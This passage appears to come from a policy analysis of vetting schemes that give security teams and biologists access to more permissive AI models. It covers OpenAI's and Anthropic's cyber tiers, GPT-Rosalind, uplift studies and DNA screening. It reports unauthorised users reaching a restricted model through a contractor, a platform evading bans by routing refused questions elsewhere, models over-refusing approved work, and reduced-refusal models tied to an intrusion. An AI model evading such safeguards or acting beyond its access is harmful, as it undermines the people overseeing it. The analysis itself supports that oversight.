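The change puts independent defenders at a disadvantage. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that large companies get a head start, while the volunteers who maintain the free software those companies depend on face automated flaw-finding without the same tools. The objection is fair about Red and GPT-6 Cyber, but too broad if it covers the whole scheme, because a volunteer can apply for Blue.

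OpenAI also scans free software projects for security flaws at no charge, and had reached more than 1,000 of them by April. It gives selected maintainers conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Scanning may be safer than wider access because it gets flaws fixed without giving more people a permissive model, but it is less useful to a maintainer who wants to investigate something the scanner missed.

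### When OpenAI cannot see the work

The purpose stated in an application is useful only if OpenAI can later compare it with what the member does. Zero data retention prevents staff from making that comparison. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its more permissive models for such "no-visibility uses". Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention. A project that already has zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

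When someone uses OpenAI's models through another company's platform, the request may reach OpenAI from the platform's account, so OpenAI knows less about who sent it, what system it concerns and why they sent it. OpenAI forbids members to resell their access or build it into products for customers. It does offer Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval, so OpenAI at least knows who they are.

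Security vendors and consultancies are a deliberate exception. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco use Blue or Red on behalf of their clients. Clients receive the findings or protection without getting access to the model themselves.

This can produce better evidence of authorisation than an individual's application, because a partner that agrees the limits of a test with its client is well placed to find out whether the client owns the systems involved. But OpenAI's risk profile then describes the partner, and it is only as reliable as the partner's checks on its clients. OpenAI says safeguards can include identity verification, defined limits and logging, depending on the work, so protection may vary between engagements.

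### Complaints and missing figures

Most of the reported complaints from approved users concern refusals. Axios reported in April that some of OpenAI's partners said its earlier models had refused dual-use questions. GPT-5.5-Cyber was supposed to reduce these refusals, but security researchers continued to encounter them. The model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. A researcher could therefore pass the strictest checks available and still have the model refuse much of the work those checks were meant to allow.

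OpenAI expected Astra to cause more such trouble at first and warned that the model's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Approved members who get an unexpected refusal can send support staff a short description of the task, with confidential details removed.

Figures on the scheme itself are scarce. The "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams in the April announcement were OpenAI's targets. OpenAI's help pages and its announcements of the May levels and August tiers do not report how many people have applied, how many it has rejected or how many members it has removed for misuse.

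A count of removals would be hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses misuse. If OpenAI also published how many members each level has and how many accounts its staff had reviewed, outsiders could begin to estimate how often vetted users turn out to be malicious, and then judge whether Red's stricter checks admit fewer malicious users than Blue's.

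## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic at first chose the members of its security scheme itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The members included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Tech Brew (2026) put the first group at "some 40-plus" organisations, and SiliconANGLE at about 50 (*Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). SiliconANGLE also reported that the 150 added in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

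Other security teams could apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on weaker Claude models. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two programs into a single one with three tiers and published what each kind of applicant has to prove.

### What the hand-picked group achieved

Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of free software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or high-severity. The members' figure comes from a survey of only some members, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

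The model clearly helped members find flaws, but it is much less clear how much safer their software became. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) relays a calculation by The Register, a technology news site, that only 516 of the 5,674 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's data were listed as patched. Anthropic replies that fewer than half of its partners reported their patches. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, followed 225 flaws linked to Anthropic and found that attackers were exploiting fewer than 0.5% of them, or one at most. Perhaps the fixes came in time, or perhaps most of the flaws were never worth attacking.

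Choosing members by hand also left out some obvious defenders. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, got full access only in June, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

People whom Anthropic had not approved were using the model from the first day. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on the chat service Discord guessed the model's web address and reached it through a contractor's computer environment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. The group kept using the model regularly, though not for security work, according to an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

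The group got in through a supplier, not a member's account, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented this. A developer that restricts a model to a few dozen customers therefore also has to control which contractors can reach it and make sure that knowing the model's address is not enough to gain access.

### From one level to three

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes two categories of risky security work under the original Cyber Verification Program. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stayed blocked for everyone. Claude also blocked high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools, by default, but Anthropic lifted this block for approved applicants.

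Approval could be fast. In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, lists "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" among the work that Claude would no longer block. ("Red teaming" means imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences.) Escape, whose whole platform is a tool for attacking systems with permission, announced that it had joined.

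When the program had a single level, Anthropic loosened safeguards equally for all these members, whether they analysed malicious software or wrote exploits. With three tiers, it can ask for less evidence where the work is less dangerous. The change also added stronger models, and all three tiers include Claude Mythos, which the public can use only in a restricted form called Claude Fable. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards passed some high-risk security and biology requests to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

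The table gives the rules as Anthropic published them at the start of December 2026. Phishing-resistant login means a method, such as a physical security key, that a fake website cannot capture.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
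| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, on any paid plan | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account | Organisations with an Enterprise or API account |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's record, which varies with the type of applicant | Proof of permission to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
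| Security controls | Login with a second factor and API keys replaced weekly; from 15 December, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant login, keys replaced weekly, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

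Activities forbidden in every tier include destroying data on a large scale, causing physical damage, extortion and "any request with stated malicious intent".

The user limits reduce the chance that a member's own staff will misuse the model. If 1 in 1,000 security professionals would do so (an invented figure), a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of including such a person, and a team of 25 has about a 2.5% chance. The risk across the whole programme is still considerable, because 200 organisations with 25 users each would have about five such people among their 5,000 users. Anthropic also requires users in the upper two tiers to belong to the team named in their organisation's application.

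Defense Access is less strict. On a Team plan, which small companies often buy, the reduced safeguards apply to every user. Anthropic advises members to give access only to people who do security work, but a company on this plan cannot limit it to some of its users.

Anthropic's software enforces some of the controls. For example, it counts the places an organisation uses and switches off access in all of them if the total exceeds the limit. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has other controls, such as background checks.

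### Working for clients

Approval covers only internal use, which means security work on the organisation's own code, products and systems. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal use if the researcher follows the bounty programme's rules. Work for customers needs a further approval for each service or product.

The reason lies in who can give the model instructions. In Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a suggested repair has far less opportunity. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of external use:

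- In a managed service, the security firm's staff operate Claude and the client gets a finished product, such as a report that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on Claude but can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic began accepting applications for these after October, for defensive work only.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can give the model their own instructions. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

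This arrangement lets hospitals and small companies benefit from Mythos even though they would never pass the checks themselves. It is weaker when the finished product is itself dangerous. For example, an attacker could pose as a client, pay for a test of somebody else's website, and receive a report on an unrepaired flaw with steps to reproduce it. Anthropic requires the client of a managed service to own or operate the systems involved, but it relies on the security firm to check this, as OpenAI does with its partners. It also asks for a company officer to sign off on the service, which at least makes a named person responsible.

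### Why members must let Anthropic keep their data

Anthropic requires data retention so it can monitor for misuse and detect malicious members. In April, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, organisations with zero data retention could not join. By July they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Since October, organisations with an existing retention exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to use the programme without retention, though the December rules limit this to internal work.

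The exemption from retention weakens the programme's main check on users' conduct. Anthropic has not published criteria for it on the programme's help page, and tells customers of Amazon's Bedrock cloud service to ask their account team. This leaves a company large enough to have an account team better placed to keep its work private than a lone researcher, who has to accept retention. Large firms may well be lower-risk on average, but without retention a malicious employee at one of them would be harder to notice.

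Anthropic's planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible organisations would store the data in cloud systems they control, so a security firm could keep its clients' secrets while software checked for misuse. In early December the system was not yet generally available. Its value will depend on whether a person can review the records when the software raises an alarm. The programme normally requires this human review, and Anthropic says it limits access on Bedrock because Bedrock does not support it.

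### Three applicants

The three applicants below are invented, and the outcomes follow from the published rules. Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

The first is a bug bounty hunter who works alone and has reported flaws to a dozen companies. The hunter applies as an individual, shows a passport and perhaps takes a selfie, and describes the work. Links to a public bounty profile should speed up the review. The hunter will probably get Defense Access within about two days.

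Defense Access covers confirming that a suspected flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals whatever their record. The two tasks overlap because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is real, so individual bug hunters may meet refusals during legitimate work. It is also unclear what evidence beginners need to qualify for Defense Access. Claims Journal describes the tier as open to researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities", but Anthropic's December list does not require one.

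The second applicant is a penetration testing firm with four testers and no accreditation. A firm can qualify for Red Team Access with any one of several proofs in its own name, such as accreditation from CREST, an industry body, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm that has none of these must provide all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old;
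- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

If the firm is 14 months old and has the other three items, it should get Red Team Access after two weeks or more. The firm presumably applied so that it could use Claude on a client's systems, but Red Team Access does not allow this. For that it must also register a managed service, and the review takes about another week.

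A firm eight months old fails the first requirement and would probably get Defense Access. But it could qualify through the other route, which has no minimum age, by reporting a flaw in free software and getting a CVE credit in the firm's name. This lets a newcomer who cannot afford an accreditation qualify by demonstrating skill. A single credit is weak evidence of honesty, though, for the same reason as a record of bug bounties.

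The third applicant is a power company's nine-member offensive testing team. It has to prove that the company has a security programme, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate (a widely used security standard) or an annual report, and that the company is listed in its sector's official registry. It names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. It also has to show its competence through certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

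The team should get Red Team Access, which suits tests of the company's offices, billing system and customer website. To test the systems that control the grid, it needs Specialized Access, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for that. The team must show that it has permission to run the tests and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government then review the application together, with no target date. The team can use Red Team Access while it waits.

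The company's defenders need only Defense Access because they do not attack anything. They may also be able to get help from the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October. The program offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect equipment such as power grids and water systems.

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models. A power company that Anthropic picked in June gets the most permissive tier, while an identical company that applies today has to justify every extra task. Glasswing's members were already selected once, but Anthropic chose them to secure critical software, which doesn't show that each of them needs to attack a power grid.

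### The grounds for refusal

In October, Anthropic listed the factors that might keep an organisation out of the programme. By December, the list was no longer on the help page. Anthropic did not announce there that it had stopped using these factors, so they remain the best public guide to how it decides which organisations to admit.

The first factor is the nature of the applicant's work. The programme "is built for defense", and organisations whose main business falls outside that scope may not be eligible. Members can still carry out attacks, since penetration testing firms qualify and Escape joined under the earlier rules. The restriction probably separates companies that attack systems to get them repaired from those that sell the means of attack for other purposes. A firm's work gives some indication of how it is likely to use what it learns. But Anthropic mostly learns about that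 work from the applicant's own description, so the factor is better at excluding firms that are open about an unwelcome business than those that conceal one.

The second factor is verification, which means Anthropic must be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does. As with identity checks on individuals, the benefit is mostly deterrence. However, an honest new firm looks much like a shell company on the day it registers, since neither has accounts, clients or a reputation. The one-year rule forces a patient attacker to plan ahead or buy an older company. It also makes honest new firms wait unless they have one of the other proofs, which are easier to get for people with money or professional contacts.

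The legal environment of the applicant's country matters because of two risks, diversion and compelled access. Diversion happens when someone Anthropic did not approve gets the capability, for example because a member lends its account to a sister company. Compelled access happens when a government forces a member to help it. The government could order the member to run requests on its behalf or hand over a list of unpatched flaws, but it could not take the model itself because members do not have the weights.

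Compelled access is sensible to consider, because a firm's good character doesn't help if the law requires it to cooperate. But the factor describes a country, so it is almost useless for telling that country's firms apart. A hospital's security team in such a country may face the same attackers as one in London, yet it can do nothing to strengthen its application. In some cases, Anthropic could reduce the danger by approving a firm in a safer country to provide the hospital with a managed service, so that the hospital gets repairs without anyone there operating the model.

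Every government, including the US government, can compel companies to some extent. The US government also helps decide who gets Specialized Access, so a European power company needs a foreign government's favour to use the tier on its own grid. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. Access can also stop for political reasons after approval. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that US export controls made Mythos 5 and Fable 5 unavailable in June until the Commerce Department allowed their return.

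The last factor about the applicant itself is its customers. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or the police, because such customers are more likely to receive the capability or repurpose it. This seems reasonable for exploits. An army and a software company may both pay a firm to find a flaw, but the army has a reason to leave it unrepaired and use it. A firm's customers are a better guide to how its results will be used than to whether the firm is honest.

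The rule seems inconsistent with another part of the programme. A government's own red team can apply for Red Team Access and has a list of evidence to provide, but a contractor that tests the same ministry's defences may find it harder to get access. One justification is that Anthropic knows who the final user is when the government applies directly. A small contractor whose only clients are police forces would still lose business, even if it only protected their email.

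Anthropic also requires more of applicants for higher tiers, which puts the strictest checks where a wrong approval would do the most damage. Scaling the requirements this way gives Anthropic no information about an applicant.

### What a refused applicant can do

In its July guidance, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered a form for reports and appeals. The December guidance has no such form for refusals. Applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends reapplying when something has changed or the evidence is stronger. In the meantime, they keep access to the public models and any lower tier already approved.

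This works well for correctable problems. A firm that applied from the wrong account, or whose second tester has just passed an exam, can fix the fault and will lose perhaps a few weeks. It does little for a firm refused because of its country or its customers, since the same reviewers would see the same facts. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information but does not commit to giving reasons, so a refused applicant may not know whether to get another certificate or give up.

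Members have little protection against losing access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic needs to decide fast when a member seems to be attacking someone, but a testing firm that has built its service on Claude could lose access mid-contract because of a false alarm.

Wrong refusals are also becoming more harmful to applicants. Axios points out that access to these models is becoming a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent and data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's newest Mythos model is available only to vetted organisations, so a refused firm has to compete against rivals that have it. An independent reviewer could hear appeals on the country and customer factors, where Anthropic's judgement is hardest to test from outside. The reviewer would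 need to see confidential evidence, including some from the US government for top-tier cases, but could at least tell the applicant which factor decided the case.

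## Biology: vetting scientists and institutions

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to selected users in April 2026. The company accepts applications only from organisations and university laboratories, so it vets the employer and largely relies on the employer to vouch for the scientist. This excludes biologists who work alone, whereas security researchers who work alone can apply for the lower tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber schemes.

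### Who can use GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind helps scientists search the literature, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. OpenAI first offered it only to enterprise customers in the United States, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In June the company opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. In October it announced sponsored access for academics in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

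The table lists OpenAI's routes for biologists. The details of the two main tiers, Discovery and Research, come from OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* as it stood in late November 2026.

| Route | Who may apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a Business or Enterprise agreement | A 5.5 model for everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring than Research |
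| Rosalind Research | The same, after a further review | A separate 5.5 model for frontier biology; a limited set of organisations also get GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities, through their lead scientist | Sponsored access, without the programming interface |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of defences against epidemics and biological attacks, in any country | Sponsored access and help with launching their tools |
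| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission includes biology research | OpenAI's general-purpose models for biological work |

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also offers access to selected US government bodies and allied partners that work on public health or biodefence.

During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form asked an institution to show that its research was legitimate and had a clear public benefit. The institution also needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It had to limit access to people with an approved need. The person who submitted the form had to pass a government ID check.

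The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require the customer to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and to cover the damages if someone sues OpenAI over use that broke the terms. That liability gives the customer a financial reason to watch its staff. But OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, so a customer that reports a suspicion risks losing a tool its scientists depend on.

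These checks cover identity and affiliation well. Authorisation is harder to verify than in security work, where a developer could at least ask a website's owner whether they had agreed to a test. The nearest equivalent for an experiment on a virus is approval from the institution's biosafety committee, which reviews particular experiments. OpenAI requires the work to be "institutionally authorized" and can ask for more documents, but its form relies on the customer's declaration.

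The requirements suit a drug company better than a start-up with three employees, which can hardly separate the duties of its privileged users. At a university, a researcher whose colleagues have access still needs an approved laboratory or workspace. Laboratories outside the United States can't use the academic plan and must get access through an institutional agreement. Those who don't qualify can still use OpenAI's ordinary models and a free plugin that connects to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

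### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says OpenAI trained the version released in June not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model was still meant to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But unlike with its widely available models, OpenAI ran no automated filter to block dangerous answers as the model wrote them. It called trusted access the primary safeguard.

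The model was only somewhat more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5. It scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory problems, compared with 55.8%, and 21.6% on a test of genetic analysis, compared with 20.4%. OpenAI had not specially trained it on virology or on making biological threats, and on evaluations of those subjects it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. A mistaken approval in June was therefore dangerous mainly because the model would answer the user's questions, and much less because of its extra skill.

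After approval, OpenAI monitors for requests that don't fit the customer's approved purpose, using classifiers, account signals and sometimes a specialist's review. Approved customers don't automatically get zero data retention. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, even though Research users have the most permissive models. This makes sense if OpenAI treats monitoring as a substitute for the further review that Discovery users haven't passed.

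### How much a model helps a beginner

GPT-Rosalind's rules keep out amateurs. How much safety this buys depends on what an amateur could do with the model in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received a protocol or training in the techniques.

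Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

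Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55% succeeded. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a beginner with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The benefit is therefore probably modest rather than very large, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

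The participants' own accounts help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. A trained biologist might have noticed the error, but a beginner may not know enough to doubt the answer or ask a better question.

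Beginners with AI do much better when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies are compatible if the main obstacle for beginners is now laboratory work.

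The models have also improved since the laboratory trial. In April, the best of ten attempts by GPT-Rosalind ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts in predicting how unpublished RNA sequences would behave. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general-purpose models attached to five targets. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The improvement since the trial strengthens Hong and colleagues' warning against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

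### What trained people gain

A scientist already has much of what the beginners lacked, including practical skill, a laboratory, and the judgement to spot a bad answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that experts will gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but little new basic competence. It adds that experts from a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These predictions are a reviewer's judgement, based on weaker evidence than a trial like the one with beginners would provide.

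A model that gives someone little new competence can still greatly increase the danger, because the danger depends on how many more harmful projects succeed. As an invented example, suppose that a model doubles a malicious beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises a malicious expert's chance from 20% to 30%, and that there are 100 such beginners for every such expert. The model then adds 0.1 expected successes among the 100 beginners and 0.1 from the single expert. The expert accounts for half of the added risk, even though the beginners' chances rose by a larger factor.

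When an access scheme admits only professionals, the risk assessment no longer has to cover beginners, only experts using a model that refuses less. The scheme can hardly avoid reducing refusals, because someone who develops vaccines has to ask about dangerous viruses and is refused far more often than a member of the public. The scientists who lose most from strict safeguards are often the ones who would need the least extra help to cause harm.

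### Working scientists among the banned accounts

Anthropic's September report on misuse describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and later changed the software to send sensitive questions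 to other companies' more permissive models.

A second researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its better models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, which Anthropic judges gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, which took about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, and one asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague.

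These people might all have passed a check of their qualifications. The second researcher had what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and two others worked on state-supported programmes. Signs of concealment, such as disguised locations, throwaway email addresses and vague reports, gave them away. Some of that concealment may have been innocent, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude at all. Anthropic banned the accounts in the two venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, which would not have applied to a scientist doing the same work in a supported country.

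Even an honest statement of purpose may be wrong. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. An interviewer would have found a sincere scientist with a real post and a sensible project. A developer therefore has to ask what the institution is for, who funds it and who receives its results. These facts are much harder to establish than whether a laboratory exists.

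Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop beginners from recreating known weapons, and Anthropic concedes that a filter cannot reliably judge intent in advanced research. It concludes that the strongest biological capabilities can be offered safely only through trusted user programmes, which would combine evidence about the account and the institution with data retention. This is close to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic already sells Claude for Life Sciences, which heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* calls a comparable product.

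Vetting programmes control a model only while it stays on the developer's computers, and scientists can download many specialised biological tools for free. One example is Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many species. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms when it trained the model, then published the weights. The omission protects against casual misuse, but someone with enough skill could obtain the missing genomes and train the model further on them. Under managed access, the makers of such tools would keep them on their own servers and admit only vetted scientists. They would then have to judge the same applicants as OpenAI, usually with far fewer staff.

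### What DNA sellers check

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this problem for about two decades. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical molecule, so the seller stands between a design on a computer and an experiment.

Careful sellers of synthetic DNA compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. They also ask who the customer is, which institution the customer belongs to and, if the order is worrying, what it is for. How closely they check the customer depends on the result of the sequence comparison. A matching sequence doesn't prove bad intent, because vaccine developers also order pieces of dangerous viruses.

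Test orders have revealed gaps in both checks. In 2006 the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a residential address. In a later test, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the DNA. The buyers in the second test were researchers, so it is better evidence that sellers failed to recognise the sequences than that they would have sold to a criminal.

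DNA sellers' experience suggests that customer checks depend on recognising dangerous orders, because sellers don't ask the harder questions if they don't see an order as dangerous. AI may make such orders harder to recognise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert at tasks that include getting past this screening. AI may also help sellers identify dangerous orders. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first members of Rosalind Biodefense, is testing GPT-Rosalind in software that assesses an order by what the DNA would do, even when the design is new.

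Competition weakens vetting by both DNA companies and AI developers. A customer refused by one DNA company can try a less careful one, much as the platform in Anthropic's first case sent its refused questions elsewhere. But a DNA company can check a delivery address and a specific molecule, while an AI developer may see only a conversation. The most useful help in that conversation may look like ordinary advice about why an experiment failed.

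### An insider with every credential

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years.

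No court tested that conclusion, because Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science in 2011 and found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with a link to a flask in Ivins's care, but the committee thought the government had overstated the strength of that evidence. The rest of the case was circumstantial, and some of Ivins's colleagues have never accepted the case against him.

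If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the attacker would have passed nearly every check in the access schemes for biologists. Ivins had a confirmed identity, a long career, a government employer, a security clearance and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. His employer was also the kind of institution that scores well on governance. Comparing his use of an AI model with the approved purpose would have helped little, since questions about anthrax were part of his job.

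More intrusive vetting might have worked better. A panel of experts, which a federal court had allowed to read Ivins's psychiatric records, reported in 2011 that the records contained enough to deny him the clearance. But an AI developer should not collect such records from thousands of scientists, and most people with a history of mental illness are not dangerous. An employer can notice a change in an employee's behaviour, which is one argument for vetting institutions and leaving them to supervise individuals.

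Suspicion can also harm innocent people. Before turning to Ivins, investigators spent years on Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute. The government later cleared Hatfill and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Both investigations began from the reasonable idea that few people had the skill and access to carry out the attack. But nearly everyone in that small group was innocent, so the base-rate problem applies here too, and a false alarm can ruin a career.

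Limiting what one trusted insider can do unobserved seems more useful than further refining judgements of who is trustworthy. In its terms for biology research, OpenAI already asks customers for periodic reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged roles, and a named person who watches for insider threats. An institution could also require a second scientist to approve the most sensitive projects before the model works on them, and send the logs to someone outside the team. A large institute could do this at modest cost, but a four-person laboratory would need an outside reviewer, who would see its unpublished ideas.

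## Auditors and independent researchers

An AI developer that wants an outside check on its work has to show the reviewer things it would rather keep secret. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees have. Most people who study AI models have only an ordinary account, perhaps with some free credit, and can lose it if their tests look like an attack.

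### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, external evaluators often saw only a developer's finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught July's intrusion into Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and stands to gain from the deeper access it recommends. Its example is still a good one, because the OpenAI models responsible were running with reduced refusals, and tests of the public product would not have examined them in that state.

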